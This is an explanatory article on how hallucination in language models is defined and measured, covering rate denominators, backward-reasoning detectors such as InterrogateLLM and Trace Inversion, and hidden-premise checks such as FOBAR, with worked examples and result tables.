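# Backward reasoning and adversarial question tests for hallucination in language models

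## What a hallucination rate measures and why testers change the question

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to write plausible continuations of whatever they receive, some of which are wrong. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated answers or claims divided by a stated total.

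Testers usually measure a hallucination rate by asking each question in one form. Researchers have developed tests that check the same knowledge in another way. In a backward test, the model receives the answer and has to recover the question, a missing premise (something the question states or assumes) or the same fact in the opposite direction. An adversarial test uses questions written, edited or selected to make a model fail, for instance by changing the wording or adding a false premise. A model with a low hallucination rate on ordinary questions can still do badly on either test. How much that matters depends partly on what the low rate measured.

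### False according to what?

Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source text, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Researchers in summarisation then applied the word to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As models grew more capable, the word also came to mean a fluent statement that is false about the world.

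These meanings can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This contradicts the passage but is true of the world, so two competent graders could mark it differently. Most cases are easier to grade. If a summary reports that a company's revenue beat analysts' expectations when the article reports that it missed them, a grader needs only the article to find the error. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the grader needs the Nobel records, which list Jon Fosse. Liu and colleagues ask testers to state in advance what counts as true and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This takes little effort and would remove much confusion.

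The standard labels add to the confusion because "extrinsic hallucination" has two meanings. In the summarisation literature, it means a claim that readers cannot confirm from the source document, which may still be true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), it means a claim that contradicts the training data or external reality. "Errors against a supplied document" and "errors against world knowledge" are clearer terms.

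Testers study errors against world knowledge most cleanly with closed-book questions, which the model answers from its training alone, without search or supplied documents. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 this way and separately measured "input hallucination", in which a model misrepresents the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. The distinction also matters when testers change the question, because never having learned a fact can explain a wrong closed-book answer but not an error about a fact in a document the model was given.

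### Hedged answers

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Graders agree that abstention is not a hallucination, but they disagree about whether a hedged wrong answer is one.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sorts every reply to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, into correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contains a mistake is incorrect even if the model hedges the mistake. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a reply counts as incorrect if it names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored, but that it is unsure. Under the rules of *HalluScore* (2026), another question-answering benchmark, a hedged mistake is an error but not a hallucination, because the model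 did not present it as fact.

The definition above agrees with *HalluScore*, though many published rates include hedged mistakes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

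### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose a model is given 100 questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 30. Testers may calculate its hallucination rate as a share of all questions (10%), of the questions it attempted (10 of 70, or 14%), or of the questions it did not answer correctly (10 of 40, or 25%).

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, as does OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues report the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and subtracting that share from one gives the error rate on attempts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of SimpleQA, keeps this measure. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of specialist knowledge from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a third denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide wrong answers by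 the sum of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) keeps that formula.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The table applies all three denominators to the invented model and to the SimpleQA results OpenAI published in August 2025 for three of its models without web access. The rates on attempts and on questions not answered correctly are calculated from the published shares.

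| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong / all | Wrong / attempted | Wrong / not answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 60% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinates less than its larger sibling per question asked, but more per answer attempted. The rate on attempts is the relevant one for someone who acts on whatever answers the model gives. The last column comes closer to measuring the model's tendency to guess, since it shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it has no right one to give.

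A model that gets 90 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 scores 50% on that last rate, twice the invented model's rate, even though it gives half as many false answers. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining often. In a 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Dividing by all questions also has a weakness, because a developer can lower the rate just by getting the model to attempt fewer questions. In Şenol's formulas, the rate equals the share of questions attempted times the error rate on attempts (in the invented example, 70% times 14.3%). Şenol tested a prompting method in which a model lists what it would need to know and rates its own support for each item before answering. Averaged over eleven models, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions.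 On the questions the models still answered, the error rate fell less, from 13.1% to 10.3%. Part of the improvement therefore came from better answers, and part came from leaving about an eighth of the questions unanswered.

Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. Jackson and colleagues found a smaller difference among the leading models of 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4 hallucinated on 64% of the remainder and GPT-5 on 81%.

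A rate also depends on how testers choose the questions. SimpleQA is adversarial by selection because it includes only questions that drew at least one wrong answer in four replies from OpenAI's models. A 40% rate on SimpleQA is therefore not a forecast of the rate in everyday use.

### Long answers

A biography or a legal memo may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so testers usually count claims rather than whole answers. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) define the rate as hallucinated claims divided by all the claims they could extract and verify. They instruct the model under test to cite sources. A language model then splits the reply into single claims, a search program fetches the cited pages, in full where it can, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. A claim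 that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one of their examples, a model's reply cites the real SimpleQA paper but wrongly describes its questions as time-sensitive, when SimpleQA required answers that do not change over time.

The rate per claim and the rate per answer can differ widely. If ten answers of twenty claims each contain ten false claims in total, the rate per claim is 5%. The share of faulty answers is 100% if every answer contains one false claim, but 10% if one answer contains all ten. OpenAI reported both measures for GPT-5 on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. Compared with its predecessor o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower rate of claims with any factual error and 78% fewer responses with at least one major error. Padding an answer with safe, obvious statements can also lower the rate per claim, because each one adds to the total number of claims.

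### Why ask again

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Any one of these answers alone would have looked like something the model knew, but all three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Their theory explains why models are prone to inventing birthdays. Nobody can infer one person's birthday from other people's, so a model that hasn't learned the date has no basis for an answer. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them after its first stage of training. If the model invents a date, it has no particular reason to answer consistently when asked again, or when asked which mathematician was born on 15 June. Testers change the question to check for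 this, since answers based on knowledge should agree however the question is asked.

Wei and colleagues asked several 2024 models the same SimpleQA questions 100 times each. They found that, for every model, the more often it gave its most common answer to a question, the more likely that answer was to be right.

A model can also give the same answer every time and be wrong. Kim and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and tried again with about ten rewordings, several instructions and different sampling settings. On 62% of these questions, at least one attempt produced the right answer. On 36%, every attempt was wrong and none expressed doubt. Some of those will be self-consistent errors, false answers that a model repeats however the question is worded, so rewording would not expose them. The 36% is an upper limit on the share of such errors,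 since a model can be wrong in a different way each time and another wording might have produced the right answer. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the 36% fell to 4%, because the models now expressed doubt at least once on most of those questions.

The 62% is also somewhat doubtful. For the typical question in that group, Gemma answered about 17% of rewordings correctly and Llama about 13%. Kim and colleagues take one correct answer as a sign that the model can access the knowledge, but it could also be a lucky guess when a question has few plausible answers.

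A model may know a fact even if its answers to the original and changed questions disagree, because the changed question may be harder. Careful testers therefore add a control, a matched ordinary question, to check whether the change itself caused the failure.

Few researchers have checked whether a different phrasing, instruction or sampling setting would fix a model's hallucinations without outside knowledge. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of the 91 papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those papers (11% of the 91) had never checked these alternatives.

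### One fact in five forms

The Nobel example can illustrate all the tests. The original question, "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?", is the forward question, which goes from premises to answer. The answer is Jon Fosse.

| Form | Question | Good reply | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer to question | "Jon Fosse" is the answer to a question about the 2023 Nobel Prizes. What was the question? | Who won the literature prize? | Whether the model can tie the answer back to what was asked |
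| Hidden premise | Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize in Literature in year X. What is X? | 2023 | Whether the answer fits the details that the question started from |
| Reversed fact | Which Nobel Prize did Jon Fosse win? | Literature | Whether the model can reach the fact from the other end |
| False premise | In which city did Haruki Murakami receive the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature? | Murakami did not win it; Jon Fosse did | Whether the model checks what a question takes for granted |
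| Rewording | Which author took the 2023 Nobel literature prize? | Jon Fosse | Whether the answer depends on the exact words |

False-premise questions also mislead people. Kim and colleagues cite a classic example from psychology, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Answering "Stockholm" would be the same sort of slip, because it is a sensible answer to a question about a real laureate. A suitable control question is "Where did Fosse receive the prize?"

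Now suppose that a model has wrongly learned that Murakami won. It names him in reply to both the forward question and the rewording. Told that Murakami won the literature prize in year X, it answers 2023, and it also answers "Stockholm". These replies are consistent, but they all rest on the same mistake. Whether a backward test detects that mistake depends on which answer the tester puts into it. If the tester uses the model's own answer, Murakami, the test needs no answer key but measures only consistency, so this model passes. The model may well fail if the tester uses the true answer, Fosse, but then the tester has to know the truth beforehand.

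## Reconstructing the question from the answer

A tester without an answer key can give a model its own answer and check whether it reconstructs the original question. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, borrowed the idea from interrogators, who repeat their questions because inconsistent accounts are a sign of lying. They assumed that a false answer no longer matches its question, so a model working backward from it will tend to produce a different question.

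### How InterrogateLLM works

1. The tester writes a few example questions with their answers, q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, adds the real question Q, and gives all of this to the forward model F. The model returns an answer: A = F(q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, Q).
2. The tester swaps the order within each example pair, so that answers come before questions, and puts A at the end. The backward model B, which may be the same model, continues the pattern by writing a question: R = B(a₁, q₁, …, aₙ, qₙ, A).
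3. The tester repeats step 2 K times with each backward model. With m backward models, this gives N = K × m reconstructed questions, R₁ to R_N.
4. An embedding model turns Q and every reconstruction into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two vectors is cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way.
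5. The score is the mean similarity between the original question and the reconstructions: s = (1/N) Σ cos(e(Q), e(Rᵢ)), where e(·) is the vector of a text. If s is at least a threshold τ, the answer passes. If s is below τ, the tester treats it as a hallucination.

Yehuda and colleagues contradict themselves on the last step. They write at one point that a score above τ predicts a hallucination, but their algorithm flags scores below τ. The algorithm has to be right, because a low score means that the reconstructed questions differ from the original.

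In their experiments, they set K to 5 and τ to 0.91. They chose the τ that best separated pairs of questions with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings in a separate collection from the website Quora. They also raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, from one reconstruction to the next, using Tᵢ = T₀ + i(1 − T₀)/K for i from 0 to K − 1. With T₀ at 0.6, the five temperatures run from 0.60 to 0.92. This makes a backward model less likely to write the same question five times.

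### A cast it catches and a cast it misses

One of the three tasks was to name a film's cast from its title and year. For *Inglourious Basterds* (2009), the dataset lists twelve actors, including Brad Pitt, Mélanie Laurent and Christoph Waltz.

Suppose a model names George Clooney, Brad Pitt, Matt Damon, Andy García and Julia Roberts instead. These five starred in *Ocean's Eleven*, so the backward model will probably generate a question about the cast of that 2001 film. If the five reconstructions have similarities of 0.85, 0.84, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.87 to the original question (invented figures), the mean is 0.854, which is below 0.91, so the test detects the error. The similarities are still fairly high because the two questions differ only in the title and the year.

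If the model names ten of the twelve real actors and adds Matt Damon and Julia Roberts, the ten correct names are still more than enough to identify the film. The backward model produces a question about *Inglourious Basterds*, the score is close to 1, and the answer passes with two false names in it. Yehuda and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which a model gave a whole cast plus one actor who was not in the film. The method has this weakness because the backward model needs only enough true detail to identify the question, so a single false detail matters less as the answer becomes more detailed.

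Yehuda and colleagues also found that a model sometimes hallucinated an answer and then recovered the original question from it, as in the Murakami example. This happened less often when several different models did the backward step.

### Rates and detection scores

The other two tasks were to give the author and publication year of a book, and the capital of a country. The tests covered 3,000 films, 3,000 books and 181 countries. For books, the researchers checked whether the author and year matched the record. For films, they divided the number of actors in both the model's list and the dataset's list by the number in either, and counted any result below 80% as a hallucination.

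By these rules, Llama-2 7B hallucinated on 87% of films, 66% of books and 25% of capitals. The larger Llama-2 13B hallucinated on 72%, 58% and 60%, and GPT-3 on 37%, 38% and 0%. It is hard to believe that the 13B model's error rate on capitals was more than twice the 7B model's, and the result may be partly due to how the checking rule was applied to the answers.

The 87% for films isn't strictly a hallucination rate, because it mixes false casts with incomplete ones. The dataset lists 26 actors for the 1995 film *Jumanji*. A model that names ten of them and nobody else has made no false statement, but its overlap is 10 out of 26, or 38%, so it counts as hallucinating. A model that names all twelve actors from *Inglourious Basterds* plus one who wasn't in it has an overlap of 12 out of 13, or 92%, and counts as correct.

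Yehuda and colleagues compared their method with SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 detector that reruns the original question several times and checks whether the new answers support the first one. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the "all three models" column, GPT-3 and both Llama-2 models reconstructed the questions.

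| Model that answered | Task | InterrogateLLM, same model reconstructs | InterrogateLLM, all three models reconstruct | SelfCheckGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | Films | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| GPT-3 | Books | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama-2 7B | Films | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2 7B | Books | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama-2 13B | Films | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Llama-2 13B | Books | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

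Yehuda and colleagues call the improvement over SelfCheckGPT sizeable, but it is at most 0.035 when a model checks itself, and SelfCheckGPT does better on Llama-2 7B's book answers. The gains are larger and more regular when all three models reconstruct the question, but the test then no longer measures only whether one model is consistent. GPT-3 made far fewer mistakes about films than the Llama models did, so when it helps check their film answers, the test partly compares those answers with GPT-3's more accurate information.

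Asking backward is still worth trying. Yehuda and colleagues noticed that when a model hallucinated, the extra answers that SelfCheckGPT collected often contained the same mistake, so SelfCheckGPT did not flag it. A backward question may expose these self-consistent errors because it differs from the question that produced them.

Their most quoted result is a balanced accuracy of 81% on Llama-2 7B's film answers, against 63% for SelfCheckGPT. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags and the share of correct answers that it passes. It is a better measure here than plain accuracy, because a detector that flagged every answer would be right 87% of the time. Unlike AUC, it depends on the threshold τ, and 0.91 may have been too strict for film questions. When the researchers scored each answer by its most similar reconstruction instead of the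 mean, all scores rose or stayed the same, which has much the same effect as lowering τ. The average AUC on films fell from 0.813 to 0.782, but balanced accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.751. Testers will probably need to reset τ for other kinds of question.

When GPT-3 reconstructed film questions from its own answers, repeating the backward step raised AUC from 0.755 with one reconstruction to 0.790 with five. Raising the temperature over successive reconstructions increased it further to 0.817, but this helped little or not at all across the other tasks and models.

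*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested InterrogateLLM on eight models newer than GPT-3 and Llama-2, from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 families. The seven benchmarks covered factual questions, conversation, arithmetic, programming and the use of software tools. InterrogateLLM's average AUC was 0.715, the best of the ten existing detectors tested. Asking the model to state its own confidence scored about 0.53, barely better than chance. The paper's own detector, trained on the internal states of other models, reached 0.804.

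An AUC of 0.715 is well below most of the film scores in the table, but the questions differ too much for this to show that the method has got worse. The score varied little between models, from 0.707 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.737 for Llama 3.3 70B. The method still seems to provide a modest signal on newer models. All eight models are open and have at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

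### One answer, many questions

InterrogateLLM is well suited to questions about capitals because an answer such as "The capital is Canberra" points to only one country. When the Llama-2 models reconstructed their own questions about capitals, AUC was 0.96 or higher. Many answers are less specific. If a model correctly answers "1945" when asked when the United Nations was founded, the backward model could instead generate a question about when the Second World War ended or when George Orwell published *Animal Farm*. Both questions fit the answer, but neither resembles the original, so the test may flag a correct answer as a hallucination.

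The example pairs in the prompt reduce the problem. If every example question is about when an organisation began, the backward model will at least generate a question about an organisation, though the examples don't show which one. The book task has the same problem to some extent, because an author may have published two books in one year. This may partly explain why scores are lower for books than for films.

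In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer and asked for any question that it correctly answers, with no example pairs to suggest the topic. They then checked how often the valid questions matched the original. For answers that combined a number with some text, the highest match rate was 40%, for GPT-4. For example, given "120 counties", GPT-4 asked about Kentucky, as the original question did. For bare numbers, the valid questions never matched the original. A test that compared questions would have marked all of these bare-number cases as failures, even though both the answer and the new question were correct.

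An abstention such as "I don't know" fits every question, so the backward model can't reconstruct the original question from it. InterrogateLLM is therefore likely to wrongly flag the reply as a hallucination. Testers should set abstentions aside before the backward step.

One way around the problem is to compare answers instead of questions. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, does this for long texts. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as first splitting a text into factual claims. For each claim, a language model then writes questions that the claim would answer, and the model under test answers them several times. The tester groups the claim and the new answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread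 across the groups. The standard formula for entropy is H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

For the claim that the United Nations began in 1945, the new question might be "In which year did the United Nations begin?" If every answer is 1945, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If the answers divide equally between 1944, 1945 and 1946, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the claim looks doubtful. The new question doesn't have to match any original question. This matters for a biography, where one request produces dozens of claims and most of them weren't given in answer to a specific question.

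The new question has to be specific. "What happened in 1945?" would produce many different true answers, and the claim would look like a hallucination. Fang and colleagues criticize reverse checks in general for this reason, since the model is less likely to return to the claim the tester wants to verify if a reconstructed question has several correct answers.

One solution is to turn each claim into a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Nations, began in, 1945), and to check each part while holding the other two fixed.

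- For the subject, a model writes a question whose answer should be "United Nations". "Which organisation began in 1945?" has several correct answers, so the question also includes other facts from the same text that have passed an initial check, such as a headquarters in New York. The score S_h is the share of answers that give the right subject.
- For the relation, the model sees "United Nations" and "1945" and has to supply the link between them. The score S_r is the share of predictions that match.
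- For the object, the model chooses between versions of the triple with different objects of the same type, such as 1943, 1945 and 1948. The score S_t is the share of choices that pick the original.

The total is F = w₁S_h + w₂S_r + w₃S_t + w₄C, where C measures how well the triple agrees with the model's other answers to the same request, and the weights set how much each term counts. The tester never has to reconstruct the question from "1945" alone.

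Fang and colleagues tested this method on passages written by GPT-3 and ChatGPT, using GPT-4 to extract the triples and write the questions. The method correctly classified 68.3% of 300 encyclopedia-style articles by ChatGPT, compared with 65.3% for an earlier method that writes one ordinary question for each passage and 62.7% for semantic entropy. Removing the subject check lowered accuracy to 54.6%, while removing the relation check or the object check lowered it by only two or three points.

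Accuracy was much higher on a second dataset of 238 biographies by GPT-3, at 83.2%, but flagging every biography would have scored 95% because only 12 were free of hallucinations. On a smaller set with the same 12 accurate biographies and 48 faulty ones, the method scored 85%, compared with 80% for flagging everything. The articles by ChatGPT are the fairer test, and on those the method scored three points higher than asking one ordinary question.

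Checking facts separately can also miss errors in how the facts are related. Fang and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity." Einstein proposed the theory and won the prize, so both triples are true, but the sentence is false because the prize was for other work. They try to catch such errors by linking triples in a graph before they compare answers, which the C term in the total measures.

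### When the backward step is at fault

The backward model can also write a bad question, not just a reasonable one that doesn't match the original. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a question whose only possible answer was 488, and it wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" When they separately asked GPT-4 this question, it correctly answered 77.

Claude 3 Opus did something similar. Given the answer "127 countries", it asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council. When asked that question, it answered 188, which is right, since five of the 193 members have a veto.

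Balepur and colleagues used 3,443 question-and-answer pairs to see how common this was. For each round trip, they judged whether the original answer fitted the new question, whether the model answered the new question correctly, and whether the two answers agreed. In 91% of cases, the result was one of these four outcomes.

| New question fits the original answer | Model answers the new question correctly | Two answers agree | What went wrong |
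| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | No | Writing the question |
| Yes | No | No | Answering the question |
| No | No | No | Both steps |

The example of 488 and the 127 countries belongs in the second row, a type of failure that Balepur and colleagues found in 33% of cases for Opus. The original answers came from an answer key, so none of these failures showed that the original answer was false. If a tester had run the same round trip on a model's own correct answers, many would have looked like hallucinations.

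Round trips can also succeed by accident. Occasionally a model wrote a question that didn't fit the answer, then answered that question incorrectly, and the two mistakes cancelled out to give the original answer.

When the answer was a whole number, several models were far more accurate at answering ordinary questions than at writing a question for a given answer. The gap was more than 80 percentage points for the Llama 3 and Command R models. When the answer was a name or other text, models were usually slightly better at writing questions than at answering them. The failed questions for whole numbers tended to involve several steps, such as adding up the legs of a human, a cat and a spider. The successful ones were mostly a single calculation or a simple fact, such as the number of days in a leap year, but few three-digit numbers have a well-known fact like that.

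The number seems to have had little effect on the questions some models wrote. Given 900 whole-number answers, Llama 3 70B wrote 379 duplicate questions. A backward test has little value if the model writes the same question whatever the answer is. When the answers combined a number and text, many of the failed questions had no clear answer because they left out necessary information or assumed something false. Nearly 60% of GPT-4's failed questions were of this kind.

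Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy at writing questions by about 15 percentage points, but it was still much more accurate at answering them. Giving it five examples didn't close the gap either, which is relevant to InterrogateLLM because its backward prompt relies on examples.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o, one of the newest at the time, was already fairly consistent on numerical answers, and current models that are much better at mathematics should have less trouble with 488. Better mathematics won't help with answers like "1945", which fit many questions however good the model is.

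It is tempting to fix the test by having the model answer its own reconstructed question and ignoring the result if the two answers disagree. That would remove the 488 case. It would also remove some real hallucinations. A model that had named the wrong cast for *Inglourious Basterds* might reconstruct the question correctly and then, on its second attempt, give the right cast. From the outside, the two cases look the same: in both, the second answer differs from the first. A control separates them better. Before testing a model's own answers, the tester can run the backward step on answers of the same type that are known to be true. If 30% of those fail, a 30% failure rate on the model's own answers is no evidence of hallucination. (How many flagged answers are really hallucinations also depends on how common hallucinations are, which a later section covers.)

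### Giving the backward model more to read

A short answer often contains too little information to identify its question, so another approach is to give the backward model more text. Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. In a test they call Blanking, the model sees the background to a problem and the answer, and has to supply the missing question. In one example, Henry goes on a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The answer is 25, and the model should ask how far Henry travelled between the two stops. (Their other test leaves the question in place and hides one part of the problem, which belongs with the hidden-premise tests in the next section.)

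The models reconstructed questions much better from a step-by-step solution than from a brief answer. Ranaldi and Pucci scored the reconstructed questions with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's score rose from 62.8 to 90.2 with a step-by-step solution, and Llama-2 70B's rose from 24.2 to 47.8.

Part of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the backward model may be able to copy the question with little reasoning. A full solution to Henry's problem is likely to end with a sentence such as "He travelled 25 miles between his first and second stops", which is the question with the answer filled in. Ranaldi and Pucci acknowledge that the text they supply may contain important parts of the question. They also note that several questions can be valid for the same answer and that BERTScore may not distinguish between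 them, although GPT-4 gave similar results as a judge.

They also had models reconstruct questions from each other's solutions, and the pairing of models affected the scores. Llama-2 70B scored 78.6 when working from its own solutions to school arithmetic problems, while Mixtral, a model from another company, scored 62.9 when working from Llama-2 70B's solutions. If InterrogateLLM's option of using a different model for the backward step is chosen, that model is less likely to share the first one's mistakes, but it may also be worse at reconstructing questions from the first one's correct answers.

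*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called Trace Inversion, which takes the reasoning a model writes before its answer and asks the model to reconstruct the question from it. Three separate checks compare the reconstructed question with the original: the similarity of their embeddings, a language model's judgement, and a program that tests whether one text supports another. If at least two checks find a mismatch, the model should abstain.

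Gourabathina and colleagues tested Trace Inversion with four models on nine datasets. They counted a decision as right if the model abstained when its answer would have been wrong or answered when it would have been right. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, Trace Inversion averaged 76.2% right decisions, against 64.8% for the best of five other methods. It came first in 33 of the 36 model-dataset combinations. InterrogateLLM wasn't among the five, so the experiment doesn't show whether working back from the reasoning is better than working back from the answer.

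Their explanation is that a hallucinating model has often answered a different question from the one the user asked. This makes sense for questions that lack necessary details or contain a false assumption, because the model may fill the gap without mentioning it, and its reasoning will then fit a slightly different question. The explanation is less convincing for plain factual errors. If a model reasons that the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature went to Haruki Murakami, a reader can still infer the original question from that reasoning, so the reconstructed question will match it.

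Even so, Trace Inversion also did well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on academic subjects, most of which have a definite answer. For gpt-oss-120b, it made the right decision 88.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the best alternative. Perhaps models that don't know an answer also tend to wander from the question while they reason, and the backward step could detect this. It would find no such drift when a model states an error clearly and stays on topic.

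## Hiding a premise and working back from the answer

A tester can hide one fact in a question and ask the model to recover it from its earlier answer and the rest of the question. This is less ambiguous than asking the model to reconstruct the whole question, because the remaining text narrows down what the answer could refer to. It is also easier to check, since the tester compares only one number or word with the original.

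### Three boxes of pencils

Suppose Maya has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 6 pencils away. She has 3 × 12 − 6 = 30 left. To check a model's answer, a tester takes four steps:

1. Ask the original question and record the answer.
2. Replace one number in the question with x.
3. Add the model's answer and ask for x: "Maya has x boxes of 12 pencils and gives 6 away. If she has 30 left, what is x?"
4. Compare the reply with the hidden number.

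Here x = (30 + 6) / 12 = 3, which matches the number in the original question. If the model had answered 36, x would be (36 + 6) / 12 = 3.5, and the mismatch would reveal the error. The tester doesn't need an answer key, because the original question already contains the correct value of x.

The check depends on the model doing the backward calculation correctly. A model that reached 36 by leaving out the 6 pencils may leave them out again, calculate 36 / 12 = 3, and accept the wrong answer. The same mistake can go unnoticed when the 12 is hidden, since 36 / 3 = 12. Hiding the 6 exposes it, because having 36 pencils left would mean that Maya gave none away. Hiding every number in turn is therefore worthwhile.

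Backward questions still miss some errors. If the model reads "gives 6 away" as "is given 6", it calculates 3 × 12 + 6 and answers 42. With the same misreading, it recovers the 3 from (42 − 6) / 12, the 12 from (42 − 6) / 3, and the 6 from 42 − 36. The backward questions contain the phrase the model misread, so it can make the same mistake again.

A correct answer can also fail this check if it doesn't depend on the hidden premise. In one problem, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour, and the question is how much she earns at the weekend. The answer is $169, but nobody can work out Friday's hours from it because Friday's pay isn't included.

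### Choosing between several answers

The Dana problem comes from Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, who used hidden numbers to choose the best of several answers. Their model answers each question five times, with some randomness. It turns each candidate answer into a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam", which the tester adds to the problem. The tester then hides each number in turn and asks for it ten times. The score of an answer y is the number of successful recoveries:

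Score(y) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1[reply p = fᵣ, with fᵣ hidden and y supplied]

Here fᵣ is a hidden number, p counts the repetitions, and 1[·] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The method selects the answer with the highest score. For questions without suitable numbers, the model judges whether the stated facts and the proposed answer are all correct, and the score is the number of times it replies "true".

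Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, skipped the rewriting, which can introduce mistakes, and simply added the proposed answer to the question. Their method, FOBAR, also takes into account how often the model gave each answer in the first place. For each candidate answer c, it calculates:

- a forward score, P_F(c), which is the share of the model's original attempts that gave c
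- a backward score, P_B(c) = (Z_c + ε) / (ΣZ + ε|A|), where Z_c is the number of successful recoveries using c, ΣZ is the total for all candidates, |A| is the number of candidates, and ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁸) that prevents division by zero
- a combined score, P(c) ∝ P_F(c)^α × P_B(c)^(1−α)

They set α to 0.5, which makes the combined score proportional to the square root of P_F × P_B. In their example, the sum of three consecutive odd numbers is 69 and the model has to find the smallest. The correct answer is 21, but 23 gets more votes. The tester hides the 69 and asks the model for it ten times with each candidate answer.

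| Candidate | Forward votes | Times the model recovers 69 | √(P_F × P_B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 16 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 0.63 |
| 23 | 24 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0.00002 |

When given 23 as the answer, the model always replies 75, which is 23 + 25 + 27. Multiplying the two scores nearly eliminates a candidate that never recovers the hidden number, however many votes it has.

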